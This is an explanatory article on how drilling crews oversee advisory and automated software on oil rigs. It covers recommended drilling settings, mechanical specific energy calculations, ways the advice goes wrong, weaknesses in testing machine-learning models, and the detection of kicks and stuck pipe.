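# Human oversight of AI advice in oil-well drilling: recommended settings, automated alerts, automated diagnosis and operator over-reliance

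## Who makes the decisions on a drilling rig, and what the software advises

In oil and gas drilling, an advisory system is software that recommends an action or raises an alert but leaves a person to act. That person is usually the driller, who works the rig's controls, or an engineer who follows the well from an office onshore. Some of these systems suggest how hard to press the drill bit into the rock, some warn that fluid may be entering the well, and some propose an explanation when drilling slows or the pipe sticks. ADNOC, the national oil company of Abu Dhabi, has deployed an AI-enabled monitoring platform across more than 120 rigs, according to MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026). Other software moves the rig's machinery itself. How well people can oversee either kind of software depends on what they can know about a hole several kilometres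 deep and on who has the authority to reject its recommendations.

### How a rotary rig drills

A rotary rig drills by turning a bit against the rock at the end of a long column of steel pipe called the drill string. A motor in the derrick, the top drive, turns the string, and a large winch raises and lowers it. The string hangs from the winch, and the driller presses the bit into the rock by letting part of the string's weight rest on the bottom of the hole. Steering equipment and sensors sit just above the bit. The sensors send their readings up through the well or through pipe with a cable inside, which is far faster but costs more. Without that cable, drillers infer much of what is happening at the bit from sparse signals and from instruments at the surface.

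Pumps drive a heavy fluid, drilling mud, down the inside of the string and out through the bit. It returns to the surface through the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole. The mud cools the bit and carries up the cuttings, but its most important function is pressure. Rock at depth holds water, oil or gas under pressure, and the mud has to hold those fluids back without cracking the rock. At any depth in the open hole, the crew therefore tries to keep

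formation pressure < well pressure < fracture pressure.

The mud in a well exerts a pressure of roughly ρgh, where ρ is the density of the mud, g the acceleration of gravity and h the vertical depth. Mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre exerts about 35 megapascals at 3,000 metres. While the pumps run, friction from the mud moving up the annulus adds to this pressure. The friction disappears when the crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe, so the pressure in a well that is safe during drilling can fall below the lower limit during a pause. Lowering the string too fast also raises the pressure, and pulling it too fast reduces it.

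Crews line the hole with steel casing as they drill, and a stack of valves called the blowout preventer can close the well if the drilling mud fails to control the pressure. Where the safe pressure range is narrow, crews may use managed pressure drilling (MPD), in which valves and pumps, often controlled automatically, keep the well pressure within that range.

### What the driller controls, and what goes wrong

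The driller adjusts three main settings. Weight on bit (WOB) is the downward force pressing the bit into the rock, rotation speed is how fast the top drive turns the string, and pump rate is how fast mud flows down the well. More weight or faster rotation usually increases the rate of penetration (ROP), the speed at which the hole deepens, up to a point beyond which the bit wears quickly, clogs or begins to vibrate. A higher pump rate clears cuttings better but also raises the pressure in the annulus. Engineers judge the result by ROP and measures such as mechanical specific energy (MSE), the energy spent to remove a unit volume of rock.

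Several problems can interrupt this work. A kick is an unplanned flow of formation fluid into the well, which can become a blowout if the crew does not control it. The usual signs are that more mud comes out of the well than the pumps put in and the level in the mud pits rises. In lost circulation, mud escapes into the rock and the pit level falls. The loss can shorten the column of mud so much that fluid enters from another layer of rock, causing a kick. Stuck pipe is a drill string that the crew cannot move, for example because cuttings have packed around it or the wall of the well has collapsed.

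Vibration can destroy the bit and the equipment behind it. A 2023 study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues), compares the drill string to a long torsion spring. In a pattern called stick-slip, the bit slows or stops while the top drive keeps turning and winds up the pipe. The bit then breaks free, spins faster than the top drive until it overtakes it, and slows again.

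A washout is a leak in the drill string that lets mud escape into the annulus before it reaches the bit. The driller sees pump pressure fall while the pump rate stays the same. A worn pump can produce the same reading, and so can a kick, in which light fluid from the rock enters the annulus and makes the returning mud easier to lift. Many drilling measurements are ambiguous in this way. Time lost to such problems is called non-productive time, and the operating company still pays for the rig during it.

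### Who decides what

The operating company is the oil company that holds the lease and owns the well plan. It usually hires the rig and its crew from a drilling contractor and buys specialist services from other firms, so the people working on one well have different employers.

| Role | Usual employer | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Driller | Drilling contractor | Sets weight, rotation and pump rate; watches for a kick and responds first |
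| Wellsite supervisor, or "company man" | Operating company | Directs the work on the rig according to the well plan |
| Drilling engineer | Operating company | Designs the well, sets operating limits and revises the plan |
| Directional driller | Service company, or self-employed | Decides when and how to steer the bit |
| Mud logger | Service company | Watches the returning mud and backs up the driller |
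| Real-time operations centre | Operating company, contractor or service company | Monitors several wells from onshore and advises their crews |
| Software supplier | Service company, contractor or independent firm | Builds the model behind the advice and the display |

The clearest account of how authority is divided among them is *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), a National Academies report on the United States offshore industry, written by an expert committee for the federal safety regulator. The committee found that the driller is universally in charge of real-time decisions. Industry representatives all told the committee that operational authority should stay on the rig. The company that holds the lease is legally accountable, so the driller may have to act within seconds on behalf of a company that does not employ him or her.

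An onshore centre complicates this arrangement but doesn't formally change it. The National Academies' *Industry Overview*, a chapter of the same report, describes round-the-clock centres at BP, Chevron and Shell, where technicians with offshore experience each monitored two or three active wells. Other companies staffed theirs only on weekdays. Crews did not have to consult the centre or get its permission. The committee still saw a risk of confusion over who was in charge during an emergency, and wanted explicit protocols for who speaks to whom. It also questioned how much onshore staff could see of what was happening on the rig. One operating company estimated that it sent to shore about 60 of the more than 6,000 data streams a rig produced. An engineer onshore may have fewer distractions than the driller but may not know that a crane is moving or that someone has changed a valve.

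Several people can be involved in acting on one steering recommendation. To bend a well, the crew stops rotating the drill string, points a slightly curved motor assembly in the chosen direction and drills ahead with the motor alone, which is called sliding. The directional driller traditionally worked out when to slide and for how long. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article *What Happens to Directional Drillers When Computers Are Directing Drillers?* reported that, by 2017, software from several suppliers was making that calculation. The operating company supplied the planned path and the permitted deviation from it. The software compared the path with measurements from the well and displayed an instruction on the driller's screen. A directional driller, on the rig or in a remote centre, could accept or ignore the instruction, and the driller then operated the machinery. At one supplier's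 centre, each directional driller tracked eight wells.

Mistakes can enter at any of these points. The plan may have changed since someone last typed it in, or a data feed may have dropped out, and the driller who receives the instruction may have trouble noticing. The arrangement also puts some pressure on people to comply. Ariel Torre of Precision Drilling, a contractor that used the software, told JPT that everyone monitoring the well could see at once when a directional driller departed from the advice. Torre added that the system had not yet been wrong in 1.5 million feet of drilling. This is a user's opinion, with no stated test to support it, and JPT noted that the advice was not necessarily the best possible move. Robert Wylie, who ran a competing software company, thought that people redesigning the work were forgetting that somebody has to answer for where the well goes.

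### Recommended settings, alerts and diagnoses

Drilling software produces three main kinds of output, and each needs a different check. A recommended setting is a value or an action, such as "raise WOB to 15 tonnes" or "slide for six metres". To judge it, the driller needs to know what the software optimises and which limits it accounts for, because the setting that drills fastest may also cause vibration that damages the equipment.

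An alert indicates that something may be wrong. Some alerts are simply lights that come on when a reading passes a fixed limit. Others rely on a calculation, such as how much mud the pits should hold as the crew pulls pipe out of the well. People who receive an alert have to decide whether the problem is real. Their task is harder when a fault develops without an alert, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look.

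A diagnosis is a proposed cause. Working out why a problem occurred, called root-cause analysis, demands more from the software and from the person checking it than detecting the problem does. For example, the fall in pump pressure described above is easy to detect, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the cause is a washout, a worn pump or a kick. Each of these calls for a different response.

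In a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) lecture on drilling automation, the speaker described a physics-based model that predicts what a sensor should read. The same difference between prediction and measurement may set off an alarm, produce advice or cause the software to take control. Other systems use machine learning, in which a program learns a statistical relationship from past data instead of working from equations for force and flow. Suppliers may call all of these "automation", so a finding about one system does not necessarily apply to another.

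### From advice to control

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to separate these arrangements. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For a kick, the stages are measuring the flow into and out of the well, recognising that the difference is abnormal, choosing to stop the pumps and close the well, and operating the valves. A computer may do all the measuring and comparison, while the choice and the valves are left entirely to the driller.

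For the later stages, their scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts regardless of the person. A joint industry project in drilling adapted the idea into a nine-point scale covering the same four functions, described in JPT's *Automation-Adoption Approach Maps Human/System Interaction*. *The Role of the Human Operator In future drilling operations* (2013), from the equipment maker NOV, uses a shorter version. A task is "manual" if only a person can do it. Under "approve", the control system can do the task but needs a person's consent first. Under "veto", it goes ahead unless a person objects, and under "auto", it goes ahead without human intervention. NOV proposed setting the mode separately for each task, so fetching a pipe and setting the weight on the bit could have different modes.

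Software that gives advice is easy to confuse with software that needs approval for each action. A driller who receives advice has to carry it out by hand, which leaves time to notice that the pipe is not behaving as expected. With approval, one press of a button starts the action. A veto requires even less of the driller, because the action goes ahead if the driller is too distracted to stop it. In closed-loop control, software changes the rig's settings itself, within limits, without approval of each change. By 2017 the contractors Nabors and Precision Drilling had introduced their first closed-loop rigs on land in the United States.

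Some systems fall between these categories. In one that the SPE lecturer showed, the driller moves the pipe, but the software calculates how hard the crew can safely pull on the string and prevents the driller from exceeding that force. In the framework that de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues set out in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, an autonomous system can collaborate with a crew and still hold independent authority to make and execute decisions.

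Suppliers are more cautious about software that controls equipment than about software that only gives advice. Hart Energy reported that Helmerich & Payne, a US contractor, offered its steering advice for use on any company's rig but kept automated sliding to its own rigs, partly because software that moves equipment needs extensive testing. This caution is reasonable because a faulty controller can act on a bad sensor reading before anyone has seen it, while faulty advice takes effect only if a person follows it.

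The driller may well follow wrong advice. Suppose an advisory system attributes a fall in pump pressure to a washout when the well is taking a kick. The crew would normally respond to a washout by pulling the string to look for the hole, but this lowers the pressure in the well and can draw in more fluid. The advice could therefore lead the crew to make the kick worse, even though the software controls no equipment. A label such as "decision support only" means that people operate the machinery, but it does not establish that an error in the advice would be harmless or that the driller would have the information to catch it.

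### Over-reliance, disuse and situation awareness

Over-reliance means following automated advice, or failing to check it, when the available evidence should have led the person to question it. A driller who ignores a rising pit level because no alarm has sounded is over-relying on the alarm, even if the well comes to no harm. Following a sensible recommendation is not over-reliance when an unforeseeable fault follows. Disuse, the opposite error, means ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. The same driller can make both errors in one shift, by accepting every recommended setting and silencing a kick alarm that has been wrong before.

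To avoid either error, a driller needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driller might notice that the pits are filling, recognise a possible kick and expect the flow to increase once the pumps stop. Software can improve this awareness by doing tedious comparisons, or weaken it by removing the driller's reasons to look. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore wanted designers to judge automation by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, as well as by its reliability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that the more capable present-day AI agents are, the harder it becomes for a person to step in reliably.

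Relying on other people can have the same effect. The National Academies committee warned that rig crews, who have the first chance to catch a kick, might come to depend so much on an onshore centre that they watched critical readings less closely. This warning was based on the committee's judgement rather than on measurements.

Drilling specialists disagree about whether it is worse for crews to misuse automation or to leave it off. Bill Koederitz, who spent 20 years designing automated drilling systems, said in JPT's *Four Misconceptions That Lead To Drilling Automation Failure* that managers who hand crews a "grab bag" of features end up with overloaded drillers, who misuse the system or leave it off. He considered leaving it off always better than misusing it. Interviews by Ottermo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is always true. Some Norwegian crews avoided functions that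 tended to produce stoppages and error messages, and in some cases this removed a barrier that the designers had built into the software to stop faults from becoming accidents.

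## How recommended settings are calculated, and how they go wrong

A driller who wants to check a recommended weight or rotation speed needs to know roughly how the software arrived at it. Most advisory systems first clean the sensor data, then work out what the rig is doing, estimate how the bit would respond to other settings, search for the best setting within the limits, display it and measure the result. An error at any step carries through to the recommendation, which still looks just as precise on the screen.

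### From sensor readings to a recommendation

ExxonMobil's advisory system is one of the better documented. According to JPT's *Mitigating Drilling Dysfunction With a Drilling Advisory System*, it grew out of a company programme in which rig crews tracked mechanical specific energy (MSE) in real time and ran frequent drill-off tests. In a drill-off test, the driller changes the weight on bit (WOB) or rotation speed in steps and notes how the bit performs at each. JPT's summary, *Challenges and Lessons of Implementing a Real-Time Drilling Advisory System* (2018), explains that the software reads eight measurements every second, including WOB, rotation speed, torque, mud flow, and the depths of the bit and the hole.

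Calculating recommended settings starts with cleaning the drilling data. Ambrus, Pacis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Training Strategies for a Quantile Regression Deep Neural Network*, prepared records from a North Sea well by filling short gaps with a straight line between neighbouring readings. They also removed physically impossible values, such as a negative weight on bit, and very large torque or pressure readings. Removing large torque readings carries a risk on a live rig, because a spike may be either a bad reading or the first sign that the pipe is sticking.

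The software then has to detect when the rig is drilling, usually by checking whether the bit depth equals the hole depth. Berezowski, Hassanzadeh and Ginde (2026), in *Do Masked Autoencoders Improve Downhole Prediction?*, also required the hole to be getting deeper, but sensor noise and brief pauses still made the result switch back and forth between drilling and not drilling. They smoothed it over 100 seconds and then over about five and a half hours. This works for old records, but a live system has to produce a result much sooner and will sometimes be wrong.

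Once it has usable data, the software estimates the rate of penetration (ROP) for each combination of weight and rotation speed. *Closed-loop drilling optimization system* (Lai, Olesen and colleagues, 2020) compares the result to a hill whose summit is the best setting. The hill changes shape as the bit enters different rock. The software searches only within permitted limits, which engineers set before drilling as minimum and maximum values for each depth interval. If ROP keeps rising with weight up to the maximum, the software recommends the maximum weight the engineers set.

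The screen shows the driller the recommended values and trends for rate of penetration, efficiency and vibration. Suppliers often sell the same calculation both as advice and as closed-loop control, and SLB's *DrillOps advisory and DrillOps automation* describes one such pair of products. Either way, the software measures how the bit responds to each new setting and updates its estimate.

### Three ways to estimate how the bit will respond

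A physical model uses equations for cutting, friction and flow. *Drilling Advisory for Automatic Drilling Control* (Oedegaard, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes a system under development that would search for the best pump rate, rotation speed and pipe-running speed by running "what-if" simulations on a digital twin, a model of the well updated with live data. A physical model can estimate conditions where there is no sensor, such as pressure partway up the hole. But its constants go out of date as the rock changes and the bit wears, so it needs frequent recalibration.

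Regression fits a relationship to records from wells already drilled nearby. An old and simple version is Bingham's formula from 1964:

ROP = K × (WOB/d)^a × N

Here d is the diameter of the bit, N is the rotation speed, and K and a are constants fitted to each field. Magzoub, Al Mansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting rate of penetration (ROP) with machine learning models*, obtained a = 0.38 for a Sudanese oilfield with one fitting method. With that value, doubling the weight would raise ROP by about 30%. In this formula, more weight or speed always raises ROP, so a search for the highest ROP would always end at the maximum permitted weight and speed. Machine-learning models can represent a point beyond which more weight stops helping, but only if crews in the earlier wells went past it often enough to leave a record.

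The third method makes small changes to the settings and measures the result, so it needs no model of the rock. In the closed-loop system that Lai and colleagues describe, the software slowly raises and lowers the WOB and rotation settings around their averages. If ROP rises whenever weight rises, the software increases the average weight, and it keeps searching while the bit is drilling. The driller sets only the limits. In an advisory system, the driller makes the changes by hand, so tests are less frequent. *Challenges and Lessons from Implementing a Real-Time Drilling Advisory System* (Spivey, Payette and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting compromise, in which a drill-off test has to last long enough to show a trend but finish early enough for the crew to use the result in the same rock.

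Rock can change in the middle of a test and alter ROP even when the settings stay the same. In well records printed in *Research on an intelligent drilling parameter optimization method using sliding window segmentation*, ROP went from 34 to 71 metres per hour over five metres of one well, while the weight stayed at about 98 kilonewtons and the rotation speed at about 82 revolutions per minute. If the driller had changed the weight halfway through, the increase would have looked like an effect of the new setting. A simple check is to go back to the original setting and measure again.

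### Mechanical specific energy, with a worked example

ROP alone is a crude target, since a bit can drill fast while wasting much of its energy. Many systems therefore also use MSE, which R. Teale introduced in 1965 for rock drilling in mines. In American field units the formula is

MSE = WOB/A + (120π × RPM × torque)/(A × ROP)

MSE is in pounds per square inch (psi) when WOB is in pounds of force, the bit area A is in square inches, RPM is in revolutions per minute, torque is in foot-pounds and ROP is in feet per hour. The first term is the work of pushing the bit and the second is the work of turning it, both per unit volume of rock. The factor 120π converts revolutions per minute into radians per hour.

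Consider an 8.5-inch bit, with an area of 56.7 square inches, turning at 120 revolutions per minute. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Lighter setting | Heavier setting |
|---|---|---|
| WOB | 25,000 lb | 35,000 lb |
| Torque | 6,000 ft-lb | 8,000 ft-lb |
| ROP | 100 ft/h | 170 ft/h |
| Pushing term | 441 psi | 617 psi |
| Turning term | 47,800 psi | 37,500 psi |
| MSE | 48,300 psi | 38,100 psi |
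| Rock removed | 39 cubic ft/h | 67 cubic ft/h |

The heavier setting takes a third more torque but drills 70% faster, so it uses less energy per cubic foot of rock. Software would recommend it whether it minimises MSE, maximises ROP or optimises any weighted mixture of the two.

MSE is useful for comparing settings in the same rock, but engineers sometimes also compare it with the rock's compressive strength to judge how efficient the bit is. In a paper summarised in JPT's *Mechanical Specific Energy*, John Macpherson of the service company Baker Hughes argues that MSE should instead be compared with the energy needed to destroy a given volume of the rock, which is a different quantity from its strength.

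### What the score leaves out

The MSE calculation does not use the last row of the table. The heavier setting produces 67 cubic feet of broken rock an hour instead of 39, and the mud has to carry all of it to the surface. At a pump rate of 500 gallons a minute, the share of rock in the mud leaving the bit would rise from about 1% to 1.7%. This may be harmless in a vertical hole with good circulation, but in a steeply inclined hole, cuttings sink to the lower side and form a bed. If they arrive faster than the mud removes them, the bed grows, and when the crew later pulls the string, the wide tools near the bit can plough into the bed and jam. Faster drilling can therefore cause stuck pipe unless the pump rate and rotation keep the hole clean.

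This is harder to notice because ROP rises within a minute of the change, while the pipe may not stick until the crew pulls it hours later. The extra cuttings also make the column of mud heavier, which brings the well pressure closer to the level that fractures the rock. According to *Adaptive model for rate of penetration prediction*, some studies have found that well pressure and the well's path are harder to control when ROP exceeds its optimal range.

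In *Automation and predictive intelligence can now help drillers make faster decisions*, Morten Welmer, technology chief of the Norwegian supplier Sekal, describes cuttings building up in a steeply inclined well section offshore Norway. The pressure lost to friction in the annulus climbed for several hours while torque, drag on the pipe and pump pressure stayed stable. A simulation suggested that rotating the pipe faster for 15 to 20 minutes would stir up the cuttings. The crew tried it, and the pressure at the bottom of the well fell by as much as if the mud's density had dropped from 1.482 to 1.466 times that of water. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it suggests that a driller who followed only torque and pump pressure could have missed the problem.

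Stick-slip, in which the drill string winds up and suddenly releases, also limits which settings can be used. More weight on the bit tends to make it worse, and faster rotation tends to relieve it. Spivey and colleagues calculated its severity separately because a setting with good ROP and acceptable MSE may still damage the bit. Lai, Ng and colleagues' slides, *Large-Scale Deployment of a Closed-Loop Drilling Optimization System* (2020), describe the closed-loop version, which stops optimising and reduces the weight when severity passes a threshold. Once the vibration has eased, the software raises the rotation speed, restores the weight and resumes the search. Drillers have long done much the same by hand.

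### How the advice goes wrong

The software's objective can be wrong even when every sensor and calculation is working correctly. For example, software without a limit for hole cleaning can recommend the heavier setting. The driller might notice fewer cuttings coming out of the well than expected for the drilling speed, or extra drag when lifting the pipe. But the driller usually cannot tell how the software weighs speed against efficiency, or whether it accounts for cuttings, unless the supplier shows this on the screen.

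Even the definition of MSE varies. JPT's *Drilling Data Raise Questions About Time of Events and Calculations* reports that drilling software might offer four versions, one of which multiplies the result by 0.35. Fred Dupriest, who introduced that factor at ExxonMobil to make unusually high readings look more plausible to drillers, now says "I never should have put it in the equation." The factor scales every value equally, so it doesn't alter the trend within a well, but it can reverse a comparison between wells when only one well's record uses it. An old record that used the factor would show the lighter setting above as 16,900 psi, so the heavier setting's 38,100 psi would look like a serious loss of efficiency when it is an improvement.

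**Biased torque or weight sensor.** Dupriest counts 14 possible errors in the inputs to MSE. Torque affects MSE most, because the turning term makes up about 99% of it at the lighter setting and 98% at the heavier one. If a torque sensor always reads 10% high, both MSE values rise by nearly 10% and the recommendation stays the same. An error that changes between tests is more serious because it can reverse the ranking, as would happen if torque read 27% too high at the heavier setting alone. Torque measured at the surface also includes friction along the whole string, so the industry committee Dupriest worked with gave separate names to the MSE of the bit and the MSE of the bit and string together.

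An error in the weight reading hardly changes the score, but it means the bit carries a different load from the one on the screen. The rig estimates weight on bit (WOB) from the drop in hook load when the bit rests on the bottom. A driller can lift the bit and check that the reading returns to zero. But in a curved hole the wall supports some of the pipe, and without a sensor near the bit, nobody on the rig can measure how much weight reaches it.

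**Stale data.** JPT found that a reading's time stamp often records when the reading reached the database, not when the sensor took it. Clocks also differ between companies on the same rig, partly because the companies' firewalls block the signal that would synchronise them. If the software combined the weight and ROP from the heavier setting with the torque from just before the change, it would calculate an MSE of about 28,800 psi, making the bit look more efficient than it ever was. A delay of some seconds in one measurement is harder to spot than a frozen curve, particularly when the time stamp looks current.

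Recommended settings can also be wrong because the software misidentifies what the rig is doing. If the crew miscounts a length of pipe, the recorded bit depth no longer matches the true one, and the software may discard real drilling data or accept readings taken while the bit is off the bottom. During sliding, a motor near the bit turns it while the drill string stays still. Software that takes rotation speed from the top drive would then use zero, and the calculated MSE of the heavier setting would fall from 38,100 to 617 psi. The driller can catch this if the screen shows which activity the software has recognised. Mislabelled readings from earlier in the shift are harder to find, because the software may already have averaged them into its estimates.

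Recommended settings can be wrong when the rock differs from that in the training wells, because the same weight on the bit and rotation speed can produce very different rates of penetration (ROP) in two layers of rock. A driller can see that the bit is drilling more slowly than predicted, but the cuttings that would identify a new layer may take an hour or more to reach the surface. Until then, the driller may be unable to tell whether the cause is harder rock, a worn bit or vibration. Crews' past decisions can also distort a model's predictions. In the deeper part of one section that Ambrus and colleagues studied, the crew had held ROP to between 15 and 30 metres per hour to steer the well and limit mud losses. A model trained on that record may attribute the limited ROP to the rock rather than to the crew's decision.

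A model that has data only for low weights on the bit has to extrapolate to high ones, where the drill string may behave differently. In a field example from *Intelligent Drilling Advisory System Optimizes Performance*, raising the weight from 80 to 120 kilonewtons at 50 revolutions per minute caused severe stick-slip and made the bit bounce. Both showed up in the software's vibration curve, and the stick-slip eased after the crew adjusted the settings. Stick-slip usually makes the surface torque swing, so an experienced driller may recognise it without help. But sideways vibration deep in the hole can damage equipment with little sign at the surface.

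One supplier's software may recommend more weight on the bit to drill faster while another's recommends slower drilling to keep the hole clean. Welmer acknowledges that targets set for steering, mechanical and hydraulic reasons can conflict. If both recommendations are on the screen, the driller can see that they conflict, but not which assumptions caused the conflict. Sekal and Halliburton built an "orchestrator" for a 2025 campaign by the Norwegian company Equinor. It combines such recommendations with limits set by the driller, so the driller doesn't have to resolve the conflict. But it may also hide a disagreement that would have given the driller a reason to look more closely at the well.

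### Tests on wells the model has not seen

Published tests of machine-learning models for recommending settings mostly measure how well a model predicts rate of penetration (ROP) at the settings a crew actually used. An advisory system also has to predict ROP at settings the crew didn't use. A model that does well in the tests can do this badly, especially if crews rarely varied their settings. A model that overestimates ROP by 30% at every setting would do badly in the tests but still rank the settings correctly.

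How researchers split their data has a large effect on a model's test score. In a random split, they set aside perhaps a fifth of the readings for testing and train the model on the rest. Drilling records are continuous, so a test reading from 2,001 metres falls between training readings from 2,000 and 2,002 metres, taken in the same rock with the same bit and sensor errors. The model can score well by interpolating between these readings, but it won't have training readings from the next well to do the same there.

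Jiao and colleagues, in *Hybrid physics-machine learning models for predicting rate of penetration* (2024), compared the two ways of splitting data on drilling records from the Tarim Basin in China. All four of their models were more accurate with a random split than when they trained on the earlier part of the data and predicted the later part. The researchers then used the random split because it gave better predictions, though they acknowledged that predicting later data from earlier data is closer to real drilling. Magzoub and colleagues cite an R² of 0.9936 from this study. R² measures how much of the variation in rate of penetration a model accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score.

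A model's inputs can also include values calculated from the one it is meant to predict. In *A Note on Predicting Rate of Penetration Using Machine Learning Models*, R² for one offshore well rose from 0.373 to 0.974 when the researchers added mechanical specific energy (MSE) and the D-exponent, both of which are calculated from rate of penetration (ROP). A model that has MSE, weight on bit, rotation speed and torque can come close to solving the MSE formula for ROP. On a rig, the MSE for a new setting is unknown until the driller tries it.

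Tunkiel, Sui and Wiktorski (2020) published records from seven wells in Norway's Volve field in *Reference Dataset for Rate of Penetration Benchmarking*, because other researchers could rarely check R² claims as high as 0.996. Jamaluddin, Yusoff and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *A New Drilling Rate of Penetration Prediction Model by Particle Swarm Optimization*. The table lists their results alongside those of two other recent studies.

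| Study | Data | Split | Average error in ROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrus and colleagues, trained on the same well | One North Sea well with several branches | Whole sections kept for testing | 27–57% |
| Ambrus and colleagues, trained on nearby wells | Four wells within 10 km | Test well excluded from training | 29–55% with the best model for each section; over 190% in the worst cases |
| Jamaluddin and colleagues | Seven Volve wells | Separate wells for training and testing | 12–13 metres per hour; 1.2 after tuning |
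| Magzoub and colleagues | 504 readings from a Sudanese oilfield | Test readings from the same field | Under 3% |

The tests by Ambrus and colleagues come closest to the conditions an advisory system would face, and they produced errors far larger than the 3% reported for the Sudanese field. Even the 29–55% range is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best model for each section after seeing the results, while an engineer starting a new well would have to choose beforehand. The errors above 190% occurred when models were trained on wells drilled without an under-reamer, a tool that widens the hole behind the bit, and tested on a well drilled with one.

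Ambrus and colleagues also had their model give a range that should contain 80% of the measured values, so that a user could see when to doubt it. This worked well for some sections. But one model's range averaged only 0.72 metres per hour wide, and by the study's own measure fewer than 5% of the actual values fell inside it. A driller who took the narrow range as a sign of confidence would have trusted the model when its predictions were unreliable.

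The error of 1.2 metres per hour in the Volve study also needs caution. It is about a tenth of the error of the untuned models, on wells where most ROP values were below 40 metres per hour. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tuning used test data or a separate validation set. If the test data helped to choose the model, the result doesn't measure performance on a new well. Magzoub and colleagues also checked whether the predicted ROP stopped rising at high weight, as it does in practice, and their preferred model passed. Other studies could copy this check.

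One remedy is to retrain the model as the new well progresses. Pacis, Ambrus and colleagues (2023), in *Improving predictive models for rate of penetration in real drilling operations*, trained models on simulated and Volve data, then adjusted them with some of the data from each new well. In four of five cases, the adjusted model had a lower error than both the original and a model built from scratch. Retraining helps least at the start of a well or just after the rock changes, when there are few new readings to learn from.

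## How software detects a drilling upset, and what false alarms cost

A driller who tries a recommended setting can see within minutes whether the bit drills faster. An alert is harder to check, because the trouble may be kilometres down the hole and may have just begun. The crew must decide whether a small change in a reading justifies stopping work, and most small changes have harmless causes.

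### Detecting a kick

Software turns the usual signs of a kick into numbers. It calculates

excess flow = flow out − flow in

and adds up the excess over time to get the gain, which is the extra volume that should appear in the mud tanks.

Flow in and flow out are both hard to measure. Rigs usually calculate flow in by counting pump strokes and assuming a volume for each. At 2,000 litres a minute, a worn pump that delivers 3% less than assumed would hide an influx of 60 litres a minute. Flow out is often measured with a paddle that the returning mud pushes aside. Cayeux (2017), in *Insights Into the Physical Phenomena That Influence Automatic Gain/Loss Detection During Drilling*, showed that one paddle registered nothing below 500 litres a minute and took up different positions at the same flow. A Coriolis meter, which measures flow from the vibration of a tube, is much more precise, but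 it is bulky and the mud needs some pressure to pass through it.

Tank level is a slower signal. Fraser, Lindley and colleagues (2014), in *Early Kick Detection Methods and Technologies*, considered a tank with a surface of 400 square feet, where a one-inch rise means a gain of about 6 barrels, or 950 litres. They put the smallest reliably detectable gain at about 10 barrels. Returning mud can also take two minutes or more to run down the flow line to the tanks. If fluid enters the well at 10 barrels a minute and the delay is four minutes, the kick is 40 barrels larger than the tank reading shows.

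Pump stops cause the most confusion. When the crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe (making a connection), mud drains from the return lines into the tanks, and the mud in the well expands slightly as the pressure on it falls, so the tank level rises without a kick. Some rock also takes in mud through small cracks during pumping and releases it afterwards, which drillers call ballooning. But real kicks often start at pump stops because the well pressure falls. Fraser and colleagues estimated, relying partly on guesses by experienced drillers, that 70% of drilling kicks in the Gulf of Mexico happen at connections. JPT's *Next-Generation Kick Detection During Connections* puts the share at 25% or more for deepwater wells and reports that few deepwater contractors used kick alarms during connections.

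When the pumps stop, mud drains back into the tanks. Software can allow for this by comparing the stop with earlier ones, which is called fingerprinting, or by calculating how much mud should return. Fingerprinting works well if the crew stops the pumps in much the same way each time. In one kick that Cayeux analysed, the influx began while the tanks were still filling from the return lines, and it was noticeable only by comparison with the calculated volume. An earlier gain of half a cubic metre had shrunk as the gas dissolved in the oil-based mud.

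Waves move the mud level in a floating rig's tanks, and moving the pipe changes how much mud the well holds. When the crew pulls pipe out, they replace the steel with mud from a small trip tank, which can show a change as small as a quarter of a barrel. Software compares the volume of mud added with the volume of steel removed. If the well needs less mud than expected, fluid from the rock may have filled the space.

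### Detecting stuck pipe

Before the drill string sticks, it often becomes harder to move or turn. The rig measures hook load, the weight hanging from the winch, and the torque needed to rotate the string. Software compares both with a friction model, which drilling engineers call a torque-and-drag model. For a straight section of hole, the section's contribution to the hook load is

pulling: W cos θ + μW sin θ

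lowering: W cos θ − μW sin θ

Here W is the weight of the pipe in mud, θ is the angle of the hole from vertical and μ is the friction coefficient.

Suppose 25 tonnes of pipe lie in a section at 60 degrees from vertical, with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.25. The section should add 17.9 tonnes to the hook load when the crew pulls the string and 7.1 tonnes when they lower it. If a bed of cuttings raises the effective friction coefficient to 0.35, the pulling figure rises to 20.1 tonnes. The software must therefore detect a change of about 2 tonnes in a total that may exceed 100 tonnes. To do this, it needs accurate data on the well's shape and on whether the crew is pulling, lowering or rotating, since each has a different expected load.

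JPT (2016) describes a method that combines this comparison with trend analysis. Trends help when the hole deteriorates quickly, because the readings start to change before they differ much from the model. Friction gives less warning of other kinds of sticking. For example, mud pressure can pin a motionless string against porous rock, and hook load and torque may look normal until the crew tries to move the string.

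Stuck pipe can also distract a crew from a kick. In another case from Cayeux, debris had packed around the string, and hook load and torque rose well above the modelled values. The crew reduced the pump rate, and the tank level began to rise. A lower pump rate normally raises the level a little, but this time fluid was entering the well. The crew began shutting in the well about two and a half hours later. In a third well, where a kick started at a connection with no other trouble, shutting in took 40 minutes. Cayeux used both cases to argue for automatic detection, but warned that false alarms and missed events would reduce trust in it.

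### What machine learning and cameras add

A learned classifier can combine many readings at once. Researchers can train it on labelled examples of kicks or stuck pipe, but these are rare and engineers often disagree about when the trouble began. Many researchers therefore train a model only on normal drilling. The model learns to predict or reproduce the readings, and the software raises an alert when the model's error becomes large.

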